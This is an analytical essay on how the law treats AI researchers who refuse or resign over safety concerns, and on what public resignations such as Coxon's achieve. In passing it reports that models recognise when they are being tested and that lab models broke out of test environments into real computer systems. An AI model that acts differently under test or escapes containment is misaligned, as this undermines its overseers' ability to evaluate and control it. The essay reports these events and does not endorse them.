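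In 1998, five therapists at a Kentucky-based healthcare company, angry about wage cuts, told their supervisor that they would see no patients until someone from senior management met them. They stayed in the building and caught up on paperwork, and the company fired all five for insubordination. The National Labor Relations Board sided with the therapists, but the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit reversed its decision in *Vencare Ancillary Services, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (2003). The judges held that employees must withhold all their work or none of it, because an employer is entitled to know whether its staff are on strike. It didn't matter that the therapists expected no pay for the day. The National Labor Relations Act might have protected them if they had stayed in the building and done no work at all.

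Ruth's offer to continue her other work therefore weakens her position under the Act, even though it makes her seem reasonable to her colleagues. OnLabor's *NFL Anthem Protests Highlight Another Flaw in Labor Law* argues that the Board has never adequately explained why this rule should apply to workers without a union. Its example is a young man who moved cars around a dealership's lot and refused any job that involved tools when the mechanics went on strike. He could lawfully have refused the strikers' work, but he lost his case because some of the jobs he refused were his own. The judge conceded that the man very likely knew nothing about labour law.

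If the five engineers instead stop all work and go home, the Act can protect their protest, provided it has a purpose that the Act covers. They would lose their pay and the company could hire replacements, but it could not fire them for a protected strike. They would not be protected if they occupied the office, because the Supreme Court has held that the Act doesn't cover sit-down strikes. The Board also doesn't protect a plan to strike, return and strike again, such as striking every Friday.

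### Whether a dangerous product is a working condition

Two nursing-home employees in New York State called a government hotline during a heatwave in July 2002, worried about dehydrated patients. The home suspended both and then fired one. In *Orchard Park Health Care Center, Inc* (2004), the NLRB voted three to two to dismiss the case. The majority commended the women but found that they had acted for the patients and not to improve their own working conditions. One member of the majority compared the patients' well-being to a factory's product, writing that workers may care a great deal about what they make, but the nature of the goods is not a condition of employment.

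That reasoning weakens Ruth's case. Her objection is that the company's product could harm the public, and the product is even less connected to her working conditions than the heat on a ward is to those of its staff. She might reply that an AI catastrophe would kill the engineers too, but they would face that risk as members of the public rather than as employees. The two dissenters in *Orchard Park* thought that caring for patients was inseparable from the job, and a future Board could agree with them. An engineer would still have to show a similar connection between public safety and her job.

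Google's dispute with staff who opposed its work for US Customs and Border Protection might have tested the point. Fortune (2021) reported that the Board's lawyers were arguing at a trial in September 2021 that Google had fired employees for protesting about that work. Google denied wrongdoing and settled the following March, which left the legal question open. One of the fired engineers, quoted in *Today's News & Commentary* (Masmoudi, 2022), concluded that Google could fire anyone it liked as long as it was prepared to defend the case, and that employees had "no real recourse".

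The Board's lawyers brought that case under a broad reading of the Act. A 2021 memo from their general counsel's office had treated some activity as protected even when employees didn't connect it with workplace concerns. A new memo withdrew it in February 2025, according to Bowditch's *NLRB Shakeup* (2025). These memos guide the Board's prosecutors but don't bind its members. They still matter to an employee because she depends on the prosecutors to bring her case.

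Control of the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) has also changed. Brightmine's *Additional NLRB Member Opens Door to Reverse Union-Friendly Decisions* (2026) reported that Republicans gained a three-to-one majority in August, enough by custom to overturn earlier decisions. On 23 September they did so in a case about employees who misbehave during an otherwise protected protest. Littler's *NLRB Returns to Mixed-Motive Standard for Punishment of Employee Misconduct* (2026) calls the restored rule friendlier to employers. An employer can now defend a dismissal by showing that it would have punished the same misconduct even without the protest.

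The five engineers do have one complaint that is plainly about their jobs. The model is supposed to do AI research with little supervision, and AI research is what they are employed to do. They would have a much better claim if they struck because they expected the model to replace them than if they struck because it might kill everyone, but that would have to be their real reason. The majority in *Orchard Park* relied partly on the women's honest testimony that they were thinking only of the patients, and Ruth would presumably testify honestly too.

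| What the engineers do | Their reason | Likely position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One declines the run and does her other work | Danger to the public | Unprotected: she acts alone, refuses only part of her work and isn't objecting to a working condition |
| Five decline the run and do their other work | Danger to the public | Unprotected: a partial strike over the company's product |
| Five decline the run and do their other work | The model will replace them | Unprotected: still a partial strike |
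| Five stop all work and go home | Danger to the public | Doubtful: a full strike, but probably for a purpose the Act doesn't cover |
| Five stop all work and go home | The model will replace them | Probably protected from dismissal, but the company may replace them |

### Reporting a danger

Whistleblower laws protect only some disclosures, made to certain people. In California, section 1102.5 covers any employee who tells a government agency, or a suitable person in the company, about something she reasonably believes is illegal. This used to be little use to AI researchers, because many of the dangers that worried them broke no law. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) made some of the companies' safety promises enforceable. An employee can now report that a large developer has ignored its own framework or made a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

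SB 53 also protects some reports of danger where nobody has broken a law, but only from employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds this definition unclear. It might cover everyone who works on information security, or only part of the safety team. Ruth builds models, so she can't be sure it covers her.

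The danger must also be specific and substantial, and it must come from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute in one of a few ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. Ruth's fear about the research model fits the last of these quite well. Someone worried about mass unemployment or government surveillance could not make this claim.

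Even a qualifying employee must choose the right listener. SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Journalists aren't on the list. Nor are outside evaluators such as METR, the organisation at the centre of OpenAI's October 2026 dismissals. A public resignation letter warning that the labs are gambling with everyone's lives could fail on every count, since it identifies no violation or specific danger and addresses the whole world. (Another part of the Labor Code forbids employers to control their employees' political activities, which might help someone who publicly campaigns for an AI law.)

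Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for these reports. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that the company must send the reporting employee monthly updates and give its officers and directors a quarterly summary. An employee can use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. The Institute for Law & AI points out that an employee could therefore use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punished her.

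The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, which is trivial for a developer with over $500 million in annual revenue. A lawsuit is a bigger threat because the employee can seek damages and a court order, and can recover her lawyers' fees if she wins. Once she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove that it would have dismissed her anyway. But if she reported a project to the attorney general and also refused to work on it, the company could cite the refusal as a separate reason for dismissing her.

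No federal law gives AI employees comparable protection. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced in the Senate on 15 May 2025, would cover reports of security failures, violations of federal law, and failures to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger from AI. It is broader than SB 53 because it has no fifty-person threshold. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, an employee could report to Congress, the Justice Department or her own boss, and could win reinstatement and double back pay if the company retaliated. By June 2026 the Senate had only sent the bill to a committee. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker*, updated on 3 August 2026, lists only one enacted law, which is against publishing intimate images without consent. If Congress doesn't pass the whistleblower bill by early January 2027,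 it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

The European Union's 2019 Whistleblowing Directive has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. On that day the European Commission also gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). An employee's report can therefore now lead to a fine for the company.

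The guide at artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the example of an employee who reports that a model with systemic risk has inadequate cybersecurity, which breaches Article 55. But someone who thinks a fully compliant company should stop building such models has no breach to report. The directive sometimes protects people who go public, but national laws often allow this only as a last resort.

People with a professional connection to a model provider can report anonymously through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Ruth could probably send a tip from San Francisco if her company sells its models in Europe. But the directive protects only people whose working relationship falls under EU law, so she would have to rely on anonymity for protection.

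### The same refusal in London

British employees can't generally be fired without a fair reason, but in December 2026 most still need two years' service before they can claim unfair dismissal. The Employment Rights Act 2025 cuts this to six months from 1 January 2027. If Ruth worked in London, her eighteen months' service would be too short for an ordinary unfair dismissal claim on 31 December 2026 but long enough the next day.

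Even with a claim, she could lose, because refusing a reasonable instruction is misconduct, which can be a fair reason for dismissal. An employment tribunal would decide whether her employer investigated, listened to her and acted as a reasonable employer might, not whether the model was safe to build. A company with five other people willing to lead the project might struggle to explain why it had to fire her.

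Whistleblowers have protection from their first day, under rules that Parliament added to the Employment Rights Act 1996 in 1998. A worker can disclose information if she reasonably believes that doing so is in the public interest and that the information shows, among other things, a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to somebody's health or safety. These rules seem to suit AI risk better than the American ones, since danger to one person is enough and nobody needs to have broken the law. But the harm must be "likely", and in *Kraus v Penna* (2004) an appeal tribunal interpreted a similar use of that word to mean more probable than not. A researcher who puts the chance of disaster at 10% might not meet that standard, even if she thinks the company is doing something terrible.

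Ruth can report a concern to her employer fairly easily, but she must meet stricter conditions to take it to a newspaper, such as not acting for personal gain. A contract can't stop her from making a protected disclosure. However, the law protects only the disclosure, not everything she does about the problem. In *Bolton School v Evans* (2006), a teacher broke into his school's computer network to show that it was insecure. The Court of Appeal accepted that the school had disciplined him for the break-in, not for telling anyone about it. By the same reasoning, a company could welcome Ruth's warning but fire her for refusing the work.

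A British union can organise the selective refusal that American law penalises. Industrial action includes action short of a strike, such as declining one kind of task, and firing someone for taking part is automatically unfair if the union has held a proper ballot and met the other legal conditions. Since February 2026 this protection has lasted as long as the action does. Employees may still lose a lot of pay. In a 1989 case, Tower Hamlets council had warned its staff that it would not accept partial work, and an officer who refused to answer councillors' enquiries lost all his pay for several weeks, although the backlog took him only about three hours to clear.

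The union also needs a trade dispute, which must relate "wholly or mainly" to matters such as terms of employment, working conditions or the allocation of work. In 1977 a broadcasting union planned to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup final to apartheid South Africa. The Court of Appeal ruled in *BBC v Hearn* that this was not a trade dispute, but Lord Denning suggested that it might have become one if the union had first asked for a contract term excusing staff from such broadcasts. Engineers could likewise ask for a right to decline certain training runs. This might work, but Parliament has since tightened the definition, and a senior judge later warned that a union can't turn a political dispute into a trade dispute just by demanding a clause about it.

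A union with enough support can make a British employer recognise it, but the employer is then required to negotiate only over pay, hours and holidays. Recognition would therefore not oblige Google DeepMind to discuss its military contracts, which led some of its staff to campaign for a union. The company could still agree to discuss them, and a union that can threaten a dispute over pay may find it easier to get a meeting about other issues.

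### Shares and exit agreements

No one can make an employee stay, but an employee who resigns is unlikely to recover unvested shares. In *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), the California Supreme Court let a company keep restricted shares that an employee had forfeited by resigning before they vested.

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. If they refused, they could lose equity that had already vested. Documents that Vox published days later showed that OpenAI had given one former employee seven days to decide. The company could also exclude people from the occasional sales at which staff could turn their equity into cash. OpenAI had no publicly traded shares, so someone excluded from these sales might hold equity worth a fortune and be unable to sell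 it.

Daniel Kokotajlo had resigned in April and refused to sign the agreement. The New York Times put his vested equity at about $1.7 million, and he said it made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. He expected to lose the money and thought the freedom to criticise OpenAI was worth the loss. His refusal also helped other people learn about the agreements, since those who had signed couldn't talk about them.

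Sam Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and wouldn't do so if people declined to sign a separation agreement. He said he was embarrassed by the provision that allowed it and hadn't known about it. Vox then published incorporation papers, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI this power. He may have signed them without reading every clause, but former employees had reason to take the threat seriously even if OpenAI had never carried it out.

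Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees in writing that it would not cancel their vested equity. It released them from their nondisparagement promises unless the promises were mutual, and said it would drop the clause from its standard exit papers. Kokotajlo kept his equity. That July, Anthropic acknowledged that it had put nondisparagement clauses in some severance agreements. It had not tied them to vested shares. It said it was removing the clauses, and it allowed people who had signed them to criticise the company.

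OpenAI's change was a promise by one company, and the law still limits these clauses only in some cases. A 2011 federal rule bars companies from impeding reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US investment markets. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the commission that OpenAI's agreements broke this rule. California also forbids exit agreements that stop people from discussing unlawful workplace acts, such as harassment. Neither protection covers a former employee who only wants to call a company reckless.

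The Labor Board went further in *McLaren Macomb* (2023), which restricted broad confidentiality and nondisparagement terms in severance offers to employees who are not supervisors. Taft's *A New NLRB Majority* predicts that the Board will give employers more freedom again. Even the 2023 decision protects the right to discuss working conditions, so there is the same doubt about whether it covers criticism of a dangerous product.

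Confidentiality duties continue after a resignation. Under a 2016 federal law, Ruth could give trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law, but not to a reporter. If her company offers her $100,000 to promise silence as she leaves, she can turn it down and lose only that money, unless her share plan also lets the company interfere with the 1,800 shares she already owns. She should read the plan, which she accepted when she joined, before she tells anyone she is leaving.

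## What a departure tells people outside the company

If Ruth resigns and publishes her reasons, most of her readers won't have met her, and they can't inspect the research model or sit in on her planning meetings. But they can see that she gave up $600,000 in unvested shares, which an engineer who was only pretending to be worried would probably have kept.

Economists call this a costly signal, an act that others believe because it would be too expensive for someone who did not mean it. It must cost more than it is worth to a pretender but less than it is worth to a sincere person. Suppose a pretender could expect to gain $200,000 from the publicity, through speaking fees and a better job. Resigning would not be worth losing $600,000, so readers can mostly rule out pretence. But if a rival lab has agreed to replace Ruth's lost shares, resigning costs her very little, and a pretender could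 afford to do it too.

An example with invented figures shows how much Ruth's resignation should change a reader's mind. Suppose the reader initially thinks there is a 50% chance that Ruth means what she says. Suppose also that 20% of sincere engineers in her position would resign and give up the shares, but only 1% of insincere ones would. After she resigns, the reader should be about 95% sure she is sincere.

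Ruth's sacrifice is weaker evidence that she is right than that she is sincere. Suppose that projects turn out to be reckless 30% of the time when engineers sincerely call them reckless, and 10% of the time when engineers say so without meaning it. Her sacrifice then raises the reader's estimate that her project is reckless from 20% to 29%. Even if she gave up ten times as much money, the estimate couldn't pass 30%, because giving up money is evidence only of what she believes. To raise it further, the reader needs evidence about the project or the opinions of other people who know it.

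The person who resigns is also not a random member of staff. If a thousand researchers estimate a danger and make honest mistakes in both directions, the one who quits will probably be among those who estimated too high. A reader who hears from her and not from the other 999 gets an exaggerated picture, although nobody has lied. (The company chooses its spokespeople with the opposite bias.)

### Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

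Jacob Coxon was a 27-year-old British researcher who had studied mathematics. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a new model learns from vast amounts of data. According to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*, he joined OpenAI in 2023, worked on major projects there including GPT-4o, and moved to Anthropic in 2026. On the evening of 8 September, he announced his resignation in a thread of seven posts on X.

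"Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, accusing OpenAI and Anthropic of racing towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by building systems that improve themselves. As Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, he thought that OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they expected any rival who won to be less responsible.

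Coxon also wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. He suggested that a temporary ban on making models more capable might be necessary. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*, he urged other researchers to reconsider their work and perhaps use the moment "to call for different conditions", which someone can do without resigning.

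Anthropic's shares begin to vest after six months, and Coxon said he had been there for four. He could have collected his first shares by keeping quiet until November. *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), cites a report that Coxon joined in July and critics who put his stay at six weeks. If either account is right, he was further from vesting than he said and knew the company less well.

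He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned equity in OpenAI, though, so anyone who thinks that frightening talk raises the value of every AI company could still suspect him of a financial motive. But he had just described OpenAI's staff as less serious than Anthropic's, which would be an odd way to promote OpenAI.

He gained a lot of attention. Somebody created a Wikipedia article about him the next day, and Gizmodo remarked that he would have more career choices than he'd had a week earlier. But we should judge his sincerity by what he could have expected when he decided to leave. Earlier resigners had reached far smaller audiences, so an ambitious person would have been unwise to give up shares in a company seeking a $2 trillion valuation in the hope of attracting more attention than they had.

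So Coxon was probably sincere, but his knowledge is less impressive than his sacrifice. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He was worried about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He did have some direct experience to draw on. For example, he said that models recognising when researchers are testing them was "a daily fact" of working with them.

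He objected because he now believed that no company could responsibly develop artificial general intelligence without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. Someone who read only that Anthropic was not "acting responsibly" might assume instead that he had caught it breaking a rule. In an interview with The Wall Street Journal, which To Vima republished, he called Anthropic's safety efforts earnest. He also thought that things "could be out of control already" by the end of 2027. Four months of pretraining research qualified him to describe the models and the mood among his colleagues, but gave him much less insight into how governments and rival companies would behave, which his forecast depends on.

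### What his colleagues confirmed

Former employees had issued similar warnings before, but this time current employees responded publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one.

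Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. He said researchers had no reliable way to align these systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards ...". Lichtenberg reported that a third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport found these responses more shocking than the resignation.

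The replies made up for some weaknesses in Coxon's position. Coxon was a newcomer who worked on pretraining, whereas Hubinger runs research meant to solve the problem Coxon described. But Coxon had given up his shares, so he was harder to suspect of advertising the company's product than Hubinger, who still worked there.

Hubinger agreed with Coxon about what people at Anthropic believe, but he did not agree that the company was behaving irresponsibly. His estimate also covered the next ten years, while Coxon was writing about the end of the decade, roughly four years away. The estimate is one person's judgement about an event with no precedent, and The Next Web pointed out that plenty of serious researchers put the figure far lower.

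The figure was not new either. Nolan compared it with a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by AI Impacts, a research group. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced systems. Outsiders therefore learned little about the range of expert opinion, but they did learn that Anthropic's head of alignment science would say this under his own name while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

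According to paddo, Zvi Mowshowitz called the episode a preference cascade, in which people who have kept an opinion to themselves voice it once they see others doing so. The public reaction may have been closer to what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. Lichtenberg notes that such a cascade can amplify a true warning as easily as a false one. A well-placed researcher who reveals an opinion he already held adds some evidence, but people who merely see Coxon's post add none, even if there are a hundred million of them.

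Still, the opinions weren't very secret. Coxon told Time that anyone who found him extreme only had to look at what the chief executives had said in public.

### His earlier departure from OpenAI

Coxon had already left OpenAI that year. He told the Journal that he moved to Anthropic because it was known for its safety efforts. He seems to have left quietly, since the reporters who wrote about him in September mentioned no statement from that time, and Gizmodo called him an "obscure AI researcher" before his posts made him famous.

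He resigned quietly from OpenAI and then, within months and for related reasons, publicly from Anthropic, which allows a rare comparison. Outsiders learned nothing when he left OpenAI, and his opinion of its staff became news only when he resigned from Anthropic.

The two departures differed in destination as well as publicity. The first time he went to a rival, but the second time he said he was leaving the industry, which is much harder to mistake for a career move. His complaint had also grown. In the spring he apparently thought that one lab was safer than another, but by September he thought that no lab could do this safely. Between the two departures, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. Fewer people might have been ready to listen if he had published the same thread when he left OpenAI.

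### Sharma's letter, Hitzig's essay and the press

On 9 February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, posted a two-page resignation letter with footnotes. He wrote about "interconnected crises" that went beyond AI, and planned to become "invisible" and study poetry. Two days later The New York Times published an essay by Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, who was resigning because the company had started putting ads in ChatGPT.

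Journalists had trouble saying what Sharma was objecting to. He had mentioned "pressures to set aside what matters most". Tech Brew's *One exit after another* said he had constantly felt these himself. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) applied the same words to the company's safety team and mentioned his concerns about bioterrorism, so its version sounds like an accusation against Anthropic rather than a private struggle. Seven months later, the Journal's article on Coxon mentioned an unnamed researcher who had left "to study poetry", warning that the world was in peril.

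Hitzig's complaint was much easier to report. People had told ChatGPT things they would tell nobody else, creating what she called an "archive of human candor". OpenAI promised to label advertisements and keep them from influencing the chatbot's answers, but she expected advertising revenue to give the company strong reasons to override its own rules. She compared OpenAI's path to Facebook's.

A reader who thought Hitzig was bitter or self-important could still consider this argument, because OpenAI had announced the advertisements and people could see whether it kept its promises. She therefore had less need than Coxon to convince strangers that she was sincere. Writing the essay herself also kept a reporter from reducing two pages to one phrase.

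A precise complaint doesn't guarantee a large audience. Coxon's was vaguer than Hitzig's, yet his thread had more than 115 million views by the following day, when Axios interviewed him, and paddo counted 169 million by 13 September. In paddo's view, the thread spread because people inside the labs confirmed it. Coxon told Wired, "I think it's basically a question of timing," referring to the recent escapes from test environments. Both explanations are plausible, but we can't determine from one thread how much each contributed.

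He had also prepared for publicity. He gave the Journal an exclusive interview, and its story appeared 18 minutes before his thread, according to paddo. Within another quarter of an hour, three accounts that specialise in AI policy had shared his posts. Interviews with Axios, Time and Wired soon followed. Some sceptics saw a coordinated campaign. Arranging publicity is ordinary practice and has no bearing on whether an announcement is true, but it does mean that the first burst of sharing was not a spontaneous public response.

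The preparation probably also improved the reporting. The Journal had time to ask why he had joined Anthropic and what he thought of its safety work, so its readers learned that he considered the work earnest. People who saw only a screenshot of his first post would have missed this.

### Speaking together without leaving

About six weeks before he resigned, Coxon signed the *Pacing the Frontier* petition. More than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies signed it, and Nolan later put the number above 1,300. The signatories included Anthropic co-founders, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki.

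A petition like this, with 1,100 signatures, can't be put down to one unusually pessimistic person, as a resignation can. But the signatories risked little. An employee whose chief executive has signed a letter has no reason to fear signing it too, and some may have found it awkward not to. Outsiders also can't tell how common the concern was without knowing how many people had the chance to sign and declined.

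The wording also allowed people with very different plans to agree. The signatories asked the US government to support a way of slowing down, but they didn't promise to slow down themselves or say that their employers were behaving badly. Someone who intended to build as fast as possible until every competitor agreed to stop could sign sincerely. Amodei and Coxon both signed, and by mid-September Amodei was still running Anthropic and Coxon had left it in protest. Outsiders would have learned far more about what the 1,100 signatories were prepared to do if they had promised to refuse to work on a particular training run.

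| Statement | Main point | Cost to the speaker | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma, February 2026 | The world faces several crises, and people feel pressure to set their values aside | His job at Anthropic | Very little |
| Hitzig, February 2026 | Advertising will tempt OpenAI to break its promises to users | Her job at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI keeps those promises |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Governments should support tools for slowing AI development | Little, since executives signed too | Who signed |
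| Coxon, September 2026 | The labs are racing to build systems that nobody may be able to control | His job and his unvested Anthropic shares | What some of his colleagues believe, because they replied in public |

The petition drew a weaker political response than Coxon's resignation did. Lichtenberg compared the resignation with four earlier warnings, including the petition, and found that none had brought such a quick reaction from both parties. Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister proposed an international treaty on superintelligence. One person's story apparently made a stronger impression on politicians than 1,100 signatures, even though the signatures were better evidence of what AI researchers think.

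### Did anything change because of it?

Several politicians and executives spoke up within a week of Coxon's resignation, but much of what they proposed was older than the resignation. The quick response makes it easy to see why some journalists credited him with changing policy as well as attracting attention. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) said his post had achieved what a decade of hearings had not, by bringing three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind the same legislation.

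Senator Bernie Sanders is the clearest example. Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, reported that Sanders agreed with Coxon and said he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. According to the Journal, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already introduced such a bill the week before Coxon resigned. The reports disagree about when the bill was introduced, but Sanders didn't get the idea from Coxon. The resignation gave him a useful new argument for it, and he told his followers that "the very people building this technology" admitted the danger.

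The executives had also begun calling for a slowdown before Coxon's posts. Pachocki called for a coordinated one on the Sunday before them. Amodei had signed the July petition, and the Journal noted on the day of the resignation that he and other Anthropic leaders had repeatedly urged the industry to slow down. On 12 September, four days after the resignation, he published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

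Amodei's remark is the closest we have to testimony from someone who could act on Coxon's warning, but he didn't say that Coxon had changed his mind. Coxon may have made the essay more urgent, or caused Amodei to publish it sooner. According to paddo, four chief executives supported the essay in a single news cycle, which would have taken some arranging. If the arranging began before 8 September, Coxon can't have prompted it. Coxon and Amodei also agreed only in part. Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving models, whereas Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

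Opinion polls don't settle the question either. Lichtenberg cited a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 64% of respondents said that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing and 77% worried about higher electricity rates. These figures don't measure whether Coxon persuaded anyone that AI could kill them. To find that out, a pollster would have to ask the same people about extinction before and after they heard of him. Coxon said in November that most of the public opposed AI for the wrong reasons, such as climate change.

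Three months later, on 4 December, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* reported that members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, but none had passed. Three months is too soon to expect a resignation to produce a law, and Coxon may have helped proposals that will pass later. So far, though, there is better evidence that politicians talked about him than that they did anything differently.

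There is clearer evidence that Coxon gained an audience. Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, asked him to testify on 5 October, when the council was considering several AI bills. She probably would not have invited him in August, when few people outside the labs had heard of him. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, the former DeepMind researcher, were also likely to appear, alongside representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to attend after Menin's office warned that the council could subpoena them, so public attention alone does not explain their decision.

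One of the bills would give whistleblowers who report a violation a share of any fines the authorities then recover. Coxon would have received nothing for his resignation thread, because it warned of a danger without identifying a violation. The same is true of Hitzig's essay. Legislators who want to hear from people like Coxon and Hitzig may need to offer something other than a reward for reporting violations.

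Coxon was not satisfied with what he had achieved. In November he told about 200 people at Stanford University, "I very much feel like I'm still shouting into the wind" (Grayson, 2026, *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown*). He thought national campaigns would achieve more than protests against individual companies. He also accused the labs of paying "lip service" to slowing down so that their employees wouldn't leave en masse. If he is right, the fear of resignations influences what executives say without changing what they build. But he had left Anthropic two months earlier and was guessing at its leaders' motives from outside.

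The political scientist Rob Reich, who was interviewing Coxon, asked what career advice he would give students. Coxon told the technically minded ones that they had about a year to contribute at labs like OpenAI and Anthropic before AI took over the work of improving itself. After that, he said, "it's all politics for all of us". A student deciding whether to apply to Anthropic could reasonably have still been unsure after hearing this.

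## Whether withheld work changes what a company does

Coxon's advice to students also implies that refusing to work will have less effect once AI can improve itself, because the labs will need their engineers less. Today, the effect depends mostly on how fast a company can replace the engineer who refuses.

### A year without Ruth

This rough calculation uses invented figures to illustrate how much work a company might lose when an employee resigns. Suppose Ruth resigns at the start of January, her company takes three months to fill the post, and her replacement gets 80% as much done. Over the year, the company loses three full months of her work and a fifth of the other nine, or 3 + 9 × 0.2 = 4.8 months.

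Suppose instead that she refuses the work, and her manager leaves it undone for two months before firing her. The company still needs three months to hire someone, so it loses 2 + 3 + 7 × 0.2 = 6.4 months of work. That is 1.6 months more than it loses if she resigns, because the replacement starts two months later.

That extra loss depends on how long the manager waits to replace Ruth. If he takes her off the work the day she refuses and starts hiring at once, the replacement arrives in April, just as if she had resigned, and the loss falls back to 4.8 months. The company pays one more salary but gets whatever other work Ruth has offered to do. If an engineer on the next team is willing, the manager could move that person across within a week and lose even less time.

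The calculation counts only the effect on Ruth's own company, so it may make resigning look better than it is. If she resigns and takes a similar job at a rival, the rival gains most of the work that her old employer lost, whereas no company gets the work she refuses to do while she stays.

Either way, the amounts are small. A lab with 1,000 researchers gets 12,000 months of work from them each year, and 6.4 months is about 0.05% of that. Executives would not change the company's plans to get it back. A team of ten would lose about 5% of its year's work to the same refusal. A project manager would certainly notice that, but he would be more likely to ask for another engineer than to question the project. Executives have a reason to reconsider only if they expect others to follow her. If a hundred researchers refused, the lab would lose more than 5% of its research, and probably much more,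 since it couldn't find a hundred good replacements in three months.

How hard an objector is to replace can easily matter more than whether she refuses or resigns. Suppose the company needs nine months to replace a leading specialist and has to settle for someone half as productive. If she resigns, the company loses 9 + 3 × 0.5 = 10.5 months of work in the first year, far more than Ruth can withhold by refusing.

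### When AI can do the objector's job

So far the calculation has assumed that nobody does Ruth's work while her post is empty. That was reasonable in 2021, when *Global Software Engineering in the Age of GitHub and Zoom* described tech workers as scarce and valuable, and therefore powerful. It is much less reasonable now. The Next Web published *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* in June 2026, and in a securities filing that October Anthropic put Claude's share of September's code contributions at over 90%. The company also estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. That estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, but the increase would be large even with a generous margin of error.

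Suppose AI agents can do 60% of Ruth's job while her post is empty. If she resigns, the company loses 3 × 0.4 + 9 × 0.2 = 3 months of work. If she refuses and the company fires her after two months, it loses 5 × 0.4 + 7 × 0.2 = 3.4 months. The extra loss from refusing falls from 1.6 months to 0.4, and it disappears if the agents can do as much of the job as her replacement.

| Share of Ruth's job that AI does while nobody else is doing it | Months lost if she resigns | Months lost if she refuses and the company fires her after two months | Months lost if the company sidelines her and hires at once |
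|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| 60% | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| 80% | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

A manager can also hand the work to an AI agent the same afternoon, without persuading a colleague who may share Ruth's doubts. An engineer asked to take over a refused project has to decide whether to accept it, and this is one of the few ways a refusal spreads. If an agent does the work, nobody else on the team faces that decision.

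But Claude is less able to replace people than its share of the code suggests. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Claude was writing a "large majority" of Anthropic's production code, yet the company did not think AI had made its research twice as fast. Part of the research time is spent waiting for experiments to run, and a refusal wouldn't lengthen that wait. The rest includes deciding what to try, checking results and working out why something failed, and the people who do this work can still withhold it.

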